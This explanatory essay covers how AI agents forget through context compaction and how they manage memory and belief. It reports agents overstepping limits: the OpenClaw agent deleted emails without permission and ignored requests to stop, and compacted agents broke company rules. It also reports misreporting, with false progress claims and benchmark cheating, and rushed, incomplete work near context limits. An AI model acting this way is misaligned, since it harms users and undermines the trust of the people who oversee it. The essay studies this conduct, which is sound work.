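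Forgetting can also protect people from threats. In another example, a gang kills any business owner who offers it too little money, to frighten the next owner into offering more. If one owner takes the pill, nothing changes, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners take it together and the gang sees them do so, the gang loses its reputation and has no reason to kill to rebuild it.

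Berker and colleagues give an example in which one player's better memory leaves both players worse off. Alice can let an investment bot called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. If Bobble remembers that the trial is over, it will behave well during the trial and then steal the money. Alice expects this, so she turns it down. If Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over, cheating would probably get it caught during the trial, so it behaves well throughout. Alice can then trust it, and both of them profit.

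All this depends on the other side believing that the agent will forget. A person can promise to forget but can't prove it, and a program could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun suggest running AI agents in trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a computer that keep their contents private and let outsiders verify which program is running there. The other side could then check that the program deletes what it has seen. These environments aren't perfectly secure, since researchers have extracted secrets from them by, for example, measuring how long operations take.

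## What do AI agents lose when their context is cut or summarised?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model outputs, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model can take in only a limited amount of text per call, so on a long task the agent has to leave some text out. Agents usually forget for this reason, unlike the shopkeeper, who took a pill because forgetting would earn her money. In experiments from 2026, agents mostly kept what they needed to finish the job, but often lost instructions about how to do it.

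### Weights, context and stored files

Training fixes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Using the model doesn't change them, so they contain nothing about the current task. The user's messages, the files the model has read and its own earlier replies all have to be in the context, which is the text the agent sends to the model with each call. Engineers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a context window of one million tokens.

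An agent can also write to external memory, meaning files and databases outside the model. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents often save the full transcript of a session, but the model still can't read more than fits in its context window. Saved text affects the next reply only if the agent puts it back into the context. Models also tend to reason less well as the context grows, so agents often shorten it before the window is full.

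### How agents shorten the record

Most current coding agents work in the same loop:

1. The agent starts a record with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and a description of the tools the model can use.
2. It adds the user's message.
3. If the record is too long, it shortens it.
4. It sends the record to the model and adds the reply.
5. If the model has asked for a tool, the agent runs it, adds the result and returns to step 3. Otherwise it shows the reply to the user and waits for the next message.

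Suppose a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix an error in a Python file. Codex reads the file, edits line 42 and runs the tests, but the test output is so long that the record passes the limit. Codex then has to shorten the record, which contains the user's request, the fix and the test failures, and the model won't see anything Codex leaves out.

Truncation deletes part of the record and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI's Assistants service, for example, offered a setting that kept only the most recent messages. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can delete the results of old tool calls while keeping the rest of the conversation.

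Compaction replaces the record with a summary. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex has the model summarise all of it, then continues from the summary. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode do much the same, though Claude Code first tries steps that take less compute, such as shortening long tool outputs.

The next compaction summarises a record that already includes the previous summary, so anything the first summary omitted is also missing from the second. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. An agent could instead go back to the saved transcript, but it would have to summarise it again for every question the user asked. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to turn 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

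### What a short summary can preserve

An agent has to summarise its context before it knows what it will need from it. Tirmazi and colleagues show that this is the same as an older problem in computer science. Alice has some data and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question about the data and has to answer it using only the message. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a given level.

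In compaction, the summariser plays Alice and the model that later reads the summary plays Bob. The researchers prove that the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message. This holds whether the questions come from a known distribution or from an opponent who picks the hardest one without seeing the summary. Any lower limit that mathematicians have proved for Alice's message therefore applies to every possible summariser. (The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model can write the shortest summary.)

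For example, suppose an agent has listed the outside software packages a project uses, and the user may later ask whether any of them are on a list of packages with known security flaws. The user's list might contain only one package, which could be any package in existence. To always answer correctly from a summary, the agent must be able to work out from it exactly which packages the project uses, so the summary must be about as long as the original list.

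Rewriting can still take less space than deleting. Suppose the project might use any of 1,024 packages, and the agent will have to say exactly which ones it uses. A summary can use one bit per package to record whether the project uses it, or 1,024 bits in total. An agent that can only keep or delete items needs 10 bits to name each package the project uses. It can't delete any of these names, because the shorter list would be the correct record for a different project. If the project uses all 1,024 packages, the list takes 10,240 bits.

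The researchers also tested a compaction service that Anthropic offers to developers, using Claude Opus 4.8. They gave the model 15,000 web addresses and told it that it would later have to say whether a given address was on the list. In three runs, it was wrong between 50.5% and 55.5% of the time after compaction, which is no better than chance, compared with 2% when the whole list was still in its context. A Bloom filter of the same size as the summary, which is a standard data structure for this job, would have been wrong about a third of the time. The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Canadian hockey, which didn't help the model recognise particular ones. Although few real tasks need a summary to identify 15,000 separate items, many depend on one exact sentence.

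### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox (for weeks, according to Fortune, 2026), but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. Her screenshots show the agent running commands to delete old emails while she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

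The explanation is Yue's own, and nobody has published an independent investigation. Fortune reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replied that she had removed all of those she could find but might have missed something.

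According to Gizmodo, the agent later wrote that it remembered her order and had violated it. That seems to contradict her explanation, but it may only have been agreeing with her complaint, or it may have found the order in a saved file. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause this kind of behaviour. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to review an inbox but not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

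The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 (37%) of the other 75. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, using the same summaries, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions, down from 30. Losing the instruction therefore accounts for much of the harm, but not all. In one session, the summary also described the task as deleting promotional emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

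### What happens when a rule leaves the context

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a broader experiment with seven models and nine tasks. In each task, the agent received a rule early on, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It did some harmless work, then received a request that it could carry out only by breaking the rule. Chen ran 1,323 episodes, divided equally among seven conditions, four of which are shown in the table.

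| Condition | Episodes in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule in the full context | 0% |
| Rule in the context before one compaction | 30% |
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule put back word for word after compaction | 0% |

The models differed widely. After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule 59% of the time and GLM-5.1 never did. (Each model had only 27 episodes per condition, so these figures are rough.)

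The agents seem to break the rule because the summary leaves it out. Chen had three other models check whether 81 of the compacted contexts still contained the rule, and took the majority verdict. The agents broke the rule 40% of the time when the summary had left it out, and never when the summary had kept it. In a separate test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without it. After Chen added the rule back to the same summary, GLM-5.1 never broke it.

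The effect depended heavily on the type of rule. For the five company policies, such as a spending limit, compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 50%. For the four general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, the rate rose by only 6 percentage points. Models have learned in training to refuse requests that would break these safety rules, so they often refuse even without seeing the rule.

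The policy's location also mattered. Violations did not increase when the policy was in the system prompt, which many agents resend in full after compaction, but they rose by 50 percentage points when the same policy was in an ordinary user message, as Yue's was.

One model can write the summary and another can act on it. Chen tried every combination of three models in these roles on the five company policies, and the table shows how often the agent broke the rule.

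| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it had written its own summaries. When it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. But with DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so Chen goes too far in concluding that the summariser matters and the agent doesn't.

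### How many instructions survive

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, took 20 sets of instructions that programmers had written for their coding agents. In each of five rounds, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compact each set to half its length using Claude Code's compaction prompt. After one round, 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds only 10%.

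Five halvings leave about 3% of the original text. Safety rules made up about 12% of the items in the larger collection that these sets came from, so most of the rules probably couldn't have fitted word for word. In the first round, the model had enough room for every rule and the prompt asked it to keep them all, so that loss is harder to excuse. The model kept 83% of the step-by-step procedures in the same texts. However, the researchers cut overlong summaries short before scoring them, which may have removed some rules that the model had kept. They also give two ranges for survival after one round across four models, 45% to 53% in one place and 19% to 42% in another, so 53% may be too high.

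Wang and colleagues found that even fewer instructions survived. They wrote 15 "side constraints", instructions that affect how an agent works without changing its goal, and inserted each into 150 long records of conversations, tool use and research. Summaries of these records kept 17% of the constraints on average. At most 29% of real instructions from coding tasks survived.

In records of agents using tools, about 90% of instructions survived summarising when the record was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer survived at 100,000. Instructions near the end were usually more likely to survive than those near the start. With one summariser, adding "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 24% to 38%. Repeating an instruction also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. None of this made survival reliable, so users can't solve the problem just by phrasing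 instructions more carefully.

### Rules that fade without compaction

A model can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with 12 models and no compaction. Each model investigated a fictional server fault under eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. In the same trials, it always obeyed the rule to include an incident number.

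Gamage's results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that prohibitions fade and requirements last. Gamage recorded results for each rule separately in only four models, and one of those, Gemma 4, almost never broke any rule. Even Mistral still followed most of the other prohibitions. At turn 25, for example, it still never used the word "however". Qwen 3.5 often failed to end its replies with a required phrase, so requirements did not always last either.

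The difference may arise because a model can see required phrases in its earlier replies and copy them, whereas following a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. Once it has used bullet points, it may copy those too. Gamage favours another explanation, that the rule gets less of the model's attention as more text follows it, but the experiment can't fully separate the two.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

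Several of the researchers tested remedies, and the simplest is to exempt rules from compaction. In Chen's experiment, putting each rule back after compaction took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations. The agents didn't become too cautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when they had the full context, including the rule.

That works if the rules are already marked for the software. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, pick out any side constraints and keep them in a separate list, which they added to every summary. The list captured more than 90% of the constraints. When they gave the acting model a choice between two responses, one of which broke the constraint, it chose the one that complied 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%.

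Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted the lines of an agent's instructions into five types. Their system keeps rules and procedures word for word, shortens facts and preferences, and gives the least room to records of past events. It can still miss a rule that looks like a fact, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". An ordinary classifier recognised only 62% of such rules, while one that estimated whether deleting a line could make some action unsafe recognised 90%.

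In 200 medical scenarios, agents using this system made the right decision 97% of the time, compared with 92.5% when they used Sonnet's summaries. But cutting off the end of the text did just as well, at 98%, perhaps because most of the important warnings came early.

Rules can lose their influence on a model even while they are still in the context. Gamage suggests repeating such rules every seven to ten turns, depending on the model. Any system that preserves rules also needs a way to remove those the user has withdrawn.

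### Why benchmark scores barely change

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that agents mostly don't do badly on long tasks, despite how much compaction loses. They tested agents on three benchmarks: reproducing the results of research papers, rebuilding a program without seeing its code, and training a small language model. They set OpenCode to compact at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest setting and at most about two at the highest.

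Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting. When reproducing papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with frequent compaction instead of about 0.60. The researchers tried alternatives to an ordinary summary, including one that also saved the full record to a file the agent could open, but none did better.

Compaction can even raise scores. VG and PS (2026), in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, tested their own company's compaction software on 100 programming tasks, using a model with a context window of about 49,000 tokens. In long sessions, the model solved 53% of tasks with compaction and 41% without. It often ran out of space because its reasoning was so long, and a shorter record left it more room. Under a 45-minute limit the benefit disappeared, because writing each summary typically took more than two and a half minutes.

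But rules disappeared from the summaries even when scores stayed the same. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original code, don't use the internet, and write an original program. Salle and colleagues found that the first summary in a run omitted about one of the three on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, although the compaction prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

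The two results are compatible because the agent can recover its progress but not its rules. It can open its files and run the program to see what still needs doing, but the rules appeared only in the user's first message. The score measures how well the finished program works, so breaking a rule doesn't lower it, and copying the original code might raise it.

Losing a rule also does no harm until the agent has a chance to break it. Chen and Wang deliberately gave agents that chance right after compaction. In the benchmark runs, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't have been the original cause.

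Real conversations show the same pattern. Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions in which people worked with a coding agent and found 269 instructions given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than the 17% in Wang's tests. This is probably partly because Wang counted only side constraints, while over a third of the instructions in the real sessions described features the user wanted. The summaries lost 6% of those, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% about what not to do or touch.

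### How far the philosophical model applies

Compaction in some ways resembles the forgetting that philosophers describe. If two conversations would produce the same summary, the model has to treat them alike afterwards, as the absent-minded driver has to treat both exits alike. Someone also has to decide what to carry forward while the information is still available, as the traveller did on the mountain path. The argument for retention applies directly to facts. If a model assigns 90% probability to a bug being on line 42, and its goal is for its successor to be accurate, its summary should convey that level of confidence.

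The weights also act like an ur-prior. When a summary omits a rule, the model does whatever its training inclines it to do with the remaining text. In Chen's experiment, agents whose summaries had lost the rule broke it about 40% of the time, close to the 47% for agents that never had a rule. This also explains why general safety rules survived better than company policies. Gamage's trials are closer to Carr's view of forgetting, since the model still has the rule but no longer responds to it.

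The comparison is weaker for instructions, because an instruction isn't a belief. "Don't act until I tell you to" is neither true nor false, so an accuracy score can't measure what an agent loses by forgetting it. The usual arguments would apply if we replaced the instruction with the belief that the user wants the agent to wait. But an agent that is 60% sure it has permission might then decide that deleting the emails is worth the risk. The instruction is meant to rule that out until the user gives permission, however the agent assesses the odds.

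Forgetting also leaves Anna unsure whether there will be a strike, but it needn't leave an agent unsure whether it may act. After compaction, a user's "continue" can look like permission, and the agent has no reason to suspect that there was ever a rule against acting. (Whether agents know that compaction is coming is a separate question.)

The philosophers' cases also assume that the earlier self chooses for its own later self. But an AI agent's software decides when to compact the context and what the summary should keep, and it may have a different model write the summary. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries in Salle's experiments, Opus 4.6 did about as well as before at reproducing papers, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. A summary is therefore often closer to someone else's testimony than to the reading model's own memory. Anna could trust her unexplained credence of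 0.9 because she knew that she had chosen it herself, for accuracy. A model that isn't told who wrote its summary or what the writer was asked to keep has less reason to assume that nothing important is missing.

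## Do AI agents know that they will forget, and do they prepare for it?

Some AI agents can tell that they are about to lose part of their record, but many can't. The traveller on the mountain path knew what would happen at the gate, and she still had her evidence when she decided what to do. An AI agent is in her position only if something in its context or training lets it anticipate the loss. Some developers have warned their models, and the models reacted to the warning. One reacted so badly that a company hid its real context limit from it.

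### What a model can tell about its own context

An agent's software usually shortens the record between calls to the model, so the model doesn't see it happen. Anthropic's context editing feature, introduced in September 2025, deletes old tool results as the context fills up. Claude Code shows the user how full the context is but doesn't show the model, according to the page for *context-awareness*, a plugin that gives the model that figure. Without the plugin, the model mostly guesses from the length of the conversation.

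A model may have learned in training that agents' records often get cut, just as Anna knows that she forgets most of her dinners. But it can't work out from this when its own record will be cut or what will be left.

Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the size of their context window at the start of a conversation. After each tool call, the models received an updated count, for example that they had used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and had 165,000 left. An early version of Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compared a model without this count to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock.

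Anthropic has since moved away from the idea. In June 2026, its *Context windows* listed two more models that received the count, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but newer models such as Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 did not receive it. By December, its *Prompting best practices* listed only the original two, and Anthropic had already retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms.

Even an exact count doesn't indicate what will happen when it reaches zero. The session might end, in which case the model should finish what it can. If the software will compact the record instead, the model can carry on, but it should first save anything a summary might omit. Anthropic suggests that developers explain this to the model. Its sample prompt states that compaction will be automatic and instructs the model not to stop early and to save its progress before the context is refreshed. A model with this prompt and somewhere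 to write is in a position quite close to the traveller's.

Anthropic also offers a memory tool that lets a model read and write files through the developer's application, which stores them. Whenever a developer includes the tool, Anthropic automatically adds a warning that the model may forget at any time. It tells the model to assume interruption, because "your context window might be reset at any moment".

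Not knowing when makes preparation more expensive. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a reset during each step of a task, and writing a note takes a tenth as long as a step. If the agent writes a note every k steps, a reset will destroy k/2 steps of work on average. The total cost per step, measured in steps, is about:

0.1/k + 0.02 × k/2

This comes to 0.11 per step if the agent saves after every step, 0.063 if it saves after every three, and 0.11 if after every ten. An agent that always knew when a reset was coming could write one note just before it. Resets happen once every 50 steps on average, so the total would be only 0.002 per step.

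Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a different countdown, which developers can still give many of the newer Claude models. It shows how many tokens the model has left to use on a job, not how soon it will forget. Compaction in the middle of a job doesn't reset it. A model with a budget of 64,000 tokens and a context window of a million could see the count approach zero while its whole record was still in context.

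A model might also learn to cope with compaction without any warning. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". OpenAI has seen it work on one task for more than 24 hours, but doesn't say whether it can tell that compaction is coming. The model might not need to know. Schwarz's robot could arrive at Shangri La with a sensible disposition because its designers knew about the gate, even if the robot didn't, and training can give a model a sensible disposition in the same way.

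### Hurrying near the limit

When Cognition switched its coding agent, Devin, to Sonnet 4.5, its engineers noticed a new behaviour that *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) calls "context anxiety". As the model approached the end of its context window, it began summarising its progress and became quicker to settle on a fix. It also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room left. Telling the model at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early wasn't enough, so the engineers repeated the reminder at the end.

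They then got better results by turning on a version of the model with a million-token context window and capping its use at 200,000 tokens. The model behaved normally, apparently because it thought it had plenty of room.

The trick also suggests that the model did sloppy work because it expected to reach its limit, not simply because it had so much text to deal with. Cognition kept the same cap on the text and changed only the apparent limit. The evidence is informal, since Cognition doesn't report how often the model hurried before or after the change. Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, yet gave very precise figures. That is puzzling if the model was receiving an exact count, and Cognition doesn't explain it.

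Hurrying can make sense if the session is about to end, because a rough but complete program may be more useful than half of a good one. It gains nothing if the software will compact the record and let the model continue. Sonnet 4.5 received the same count in both cases, so it may have been preparing sensibly for the session to end when the record was going to be compacted instead.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and found that compaction didn't stop it, because the model was still continuing the same session, with a shortened record. So its engineers cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with a handover document. The fresh agent remembered less but did better work. When they later ran the same system with Opus 4.5, the hurrying had disappeared and the resets were "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. The engineer who built a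 related system says only that Opus 4.5 "largely" removed the hurrying.

This behaviour persists in some later models. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise its work and hand it over, or cuts its work short. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says this is rare and mostly happens when the software shows the model how many tokens remain. The company's general advice for its current models, up to Fable 5.2, still says that Claude may try to finish early as it approaches the limit.

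Anthropic advises developers not to show Fable 5 a count of its remaining context if they can avoid it. If they must, they can reassure the model that it has "ample context remaining" and shouldn't stop or summarise because of context limits. This advice may well improve the work, but it also discourages the model from preparing to forget. An agent that uses information well has no reason to avoid learning how soon it will forget. Developers hide the count because the model uses it badly, much as Bénabou and Tirole's student would rather not remember a discouraging review that she considers accurate.

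Hiding the limit from a model is reasonable if the surrounding software reliably saves whatever matters. But summaries often omit users' rules, and a model that doesn't expect compaction has no particular reason to write those rules down first.

### Writing notes and trusting them

Sonnet 4.5 also prepared in a more useful way, often writing summaries and notes to files without being asked, partly for its own later use. Cognition saw more of this as the context filled up. Its engineers hoped these notes could replace some of Devin's own memory system, but performance got worse when they relied on them. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and in Cognition's words "the model didn't know what it didn't know". Sonnet 4.5 sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

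These observations are from September 2025, and newer models seem to use notes better. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that Fable 5 does particularly well when it can record lessons from earlier runs and look them up. Claude Code now routinely relies on notes. Each session starts with a fresh context, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, instructions written by the user and notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences carry over.

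An agent doesn't have to do all of this in advance. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and revises the stored memories. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it can find patterns that a single agent can't, such as recurring mistakes. With hindsight, the process can also identify which information agents needed in later sessions. It only works if the software has kept the old sessions.

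Good notes are useful only if the later agent reads them and gives them the right weight. Anthropic's memory tool comes with an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else. So when a model using the tool reads its notes, that doesn't show that it would have thought to read them without the instruction, or that it has judged them reliable.

Models can apparently read too much into what earlier sessions left behind. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of an Anthropic engineering post, describes later sessions that saw progress on a project and wrongly declared the whole project finished. Like Anna when she counts Ben's report twice, the agent draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports. It also overlooks the fact that someone started another session, which they would have had less reason to do if the work were complete.

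False notes are harder to deal with than incomplete ones. Models sometimes report progress they haven't made. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, an instruction to check every claim of progress against a tool result nearly eliminated such reports, even on tasks designed to produce them. But if a false report gets into the notes and compaction removes the tool results, the later model has a record of success and nothing to check it against, like the traveller who took the sea path but remembers mountains.

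A model can sensibly treat such a record as testimony. Anthropic recommends a similar instruction for agents that handle payments or financial records. The agent may say that a check was done only if a tool result in the current session showed it before the agent acted. Otherwise it should "name who told you about it". An agent that finds "account verified" in a file from last week would say that this came from its notes.

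Researchers could get better evidence by planting errors in a model's notes and measuring how often the model catches them. They could tell some models that the notes are their own and others that a stranger wrote them, then see whether the first group checks less. Neither Cognition's report nor Anthropic's guides describes a test like this. They show that models write and use notes, but not whether models trust those notes the right amount.

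### Training a model to manage its memory

Developers can also train a model to prepare for forgetting, rather than telling it to. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a model with 7 billion weights to answer several questions at once by searching for information. At each turn, the model wrote a short passage containing its reasoning and anything it needed to keep. The software then deleted the older passages and search results. The model was therefore certain to lose its earlier text every turn, and it could keep information only by writing it down again.

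The reward depended on whether the final answers were correct, not on whether the notes were short or complete. But if the model dropped a fact it needed, it was more likely to answer wrongly. It learned to keep a separate record for each question, with what it had found and what it still had to look up.

The researchers trained the model on pairs of questions and tested it on sets of up to 16. On the largest sets, it answered 3.5 times as many questions correctly as a model twice its size that kept its full history, and its longest context was 3.7 times shorter. But it still answered only about two of the 16 questions correctly.

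*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two models. One decides whether to add, change or delete entries in a store of memories, and the other answers questions from it. The first model receives a reward when the second answers correctly. Suppose a user mentions adopting a dog called Buddy, and later another called Scout. Before training, the first model might treat this as a contradiction and replace Buddy with Scout. After training, it records that the user has two dogs.

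In both experiments, the model learns to keep whatever helps it answer the kinds of questions it is trained on. This is a good way to preserve facts about dogs, but it wouldn't teach a model to preserve an instruction like Summer Yue's, to wait for permission before deleting emails, unless some training tasks penalised acting without permission.

It is also unclear whether a model trained this way expects to forget or has only acquired the habit of writing things down. One could test this by telling the model that the software will delete nothing this time. It should then write less if it was preparing to forget, but not if it was only following a habit.

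### Preparing for a loss and minding it

Anna wanted her later self to keep a credence of 0.9 because she wanted that self to be accurate. She didn't have to value the memory of the sailor for its own sake. Similarly, an agent that saves its progress so that it can finish a job has a reason to avoid losing information only until the job is done.

Everything that Cognition and Anthropic describe fits this more modest kind of preference, or no preference at all. Hurrying made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to finish something before the limit, but it did not preserve the model's record. Its notes did preserve information, but Cognition thought the model had probably learned to write them in training. The pattern of behaviour called "context anxiety" is not evidence that the model feels anxious.

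Asking a model whether it minds forgetting wouldn't tell us much either, because models learn from human writing about memory and loss and could produce a moving answer for that reason alone.

A more informative test would give the agent a record of its own that is no longer useful to it or anyone else, and let it keep the record only by accepting a lower score on its next task. Experimenters would have to vary the wording, and sometimes offer the same trade for another agent's record, to rule out a general habit of saving files. If the agent consistently accepted a lower score to keep its own record but not the other agent's, that would be some evidence of a preference about its own memory. Neither company reports having tried this.

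## What should an AI agent store for its later self?

An agent that expects to lose part of its record and can leave notes for its later self has to choose what to put in them. It could save its evidence, its conclusion, how confident it is, or only what it should do next. The best choice depends on what its later self will have to decide and what it may learn in the meantime.

### Four notes about one failure

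Suppose an agent is planning deliveries and asks a traffic service, API X, for data. (An API is an interface through which one program makes requests of another.) Three calls in five minutes time out. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the service is overloaded and a 20% chance that it has closed for good. It switches to a slower service, API Y, and is about to lose its record. It could leave any of these notes:

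| Note | What a later agent can do with it | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| "Three calls to API X timed out between 14:00 and 14:05" | Draw its own conclusion, and revise it if the evidence turns out to be faulty | Skip the reasoning, or save much space when the log is long |
| "API X failed" | Act at once | Tell whether the failure was temporary, or how sure the agent was |
| "API X: 80% overloaded, 20% closed" | Decide whether trying again is worthwhile, and update on new evidence | Correct the figures if the evidence was faulty |
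| "Use API Y" | Act at once, with very little to read | Notice when the reason for the advice no longer holds |

The argument for retention supports the third note, since that note passes on exactly the credences the earlier agent would want its successor to have. But suppose the later agent learns its own network was down at 14:00. Then the timeouts were no evidence against API X. An agent with the first note can see this, but an agent with only the percentages can't tell what they were based on.

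### Why a full belief state is enough

Researchers often model such an agent with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state that the agent can't see directly. Each action may change the state. It also brings a reward that depends on the state and an observation that gives a clue about it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and what the agent does from now on.

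The agent's belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything it has observed. Since the future depends on the past only through the present state, two histories that lead to the same belief state give every plan the same expected reward. The agent therefore loses nothing by forgetting which history happened. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to Karl Johan Åström's 1965 work.

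The agent doesn't need the history to update its beliefs either. If b is the old belief state, and the agent takes action a and observes o, the new probability of each state s′ is proportional to:

P(o given s′ and a) × Σ over s of P(s′ given s and a) × b(s)

For API X, suppose an overloaded service has a 75% chance of recovering within an hour, a closed one never reopens, and a working one always answers. An hour after the timeouts, the agent should think it 60% likely that the service works, 20% likely that it is still overloaded and 20% likely that it has closed. If the agent calls again and the call times out, the probability that the service works drops to 0 and the other two rise to 50% each. The agent can calculate these probabilities without the log of the first three calls.

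The belief state has to cover everything that later evidence might bear on. In the mountain hut example, Anna's credence that the hut is open is 0.5 whether Ben said "open" and Carla said "closed" or the reverse. If she then learns that Ben was only guessing, her credence should be 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A belief state about the hut alone would be the same in both cases, so it would have to include Ben's reliability as well to distinguish them.

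That requirement makes a full belief state impractical. An agent that is unsure about 20 yes-or-no facts would need about a million probabilities to cover every combination. It would also need to know how likely each observation is in each state, and nobody can supply those figures for an ordinary software project or inbox. In many tasks the agent can't even list the possibilities in advance. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) avoids these problems by using simple text games, for which the researchers write out the possible states and update rules by hand. They use this setup to isolate whether an agent chooses better when it can see an explicit belief, and don't propose it as a practical method.

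### How "API X failed" entrenches itself

Many memory systems for AI agents store conclusions like the second note. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leads to "self-reinforcing error". An agent that reads "API X failed" avoids API X, so it never finds out that the service has recovered.

In the example, suppose a call takes one minute, and API X would save the agent 20 minutes if it worked. An hour after the timeouts, the agent with the percentages expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11 minutes by trying again. An agent that takes "failed" to mean "closed" expects to lose a minute, so it doesn't try. Conditionalization couldn't lower this agent's certainty whatever evidence it saw, and by not trying, the agent also stops collecting evidence that would show it was wrong. Changing the note to "API X works" replaces one certainty with another, and the next timeout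 may reverse it.

Liao and colleagues' system, BeliefMem, instead stores several possible conclusions about each subject, with a score between 0 and 1 for each. A language model reads each new observation, picks out the conclusions it supports and estimates the strength of that support. If a conclusion has a score of p and the new support has a strength of d, its new score is:

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d)

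A conclusion with a score of 0.4 that receives support of 0.5 rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This noisy-OR rule treats the old score and the new support as independent chances of establishing the conclusion, and calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. BeliefMem caps scores at 0.99, so it never stores a conclusion as certain. When the agent looks up API X, it receives up to four conclusions with their scores.

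### How BeliefMem differs from Bayesian updating

Liao and colleagues describe the scores as confidence levels for ranking and updating, not as calibrated probabilities. The scores of competing conclusions needn't add up to 1. A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9 no matter how weak its evidence is, so "overloaded" and "closed" could both start at 0.7 after the same timeout.

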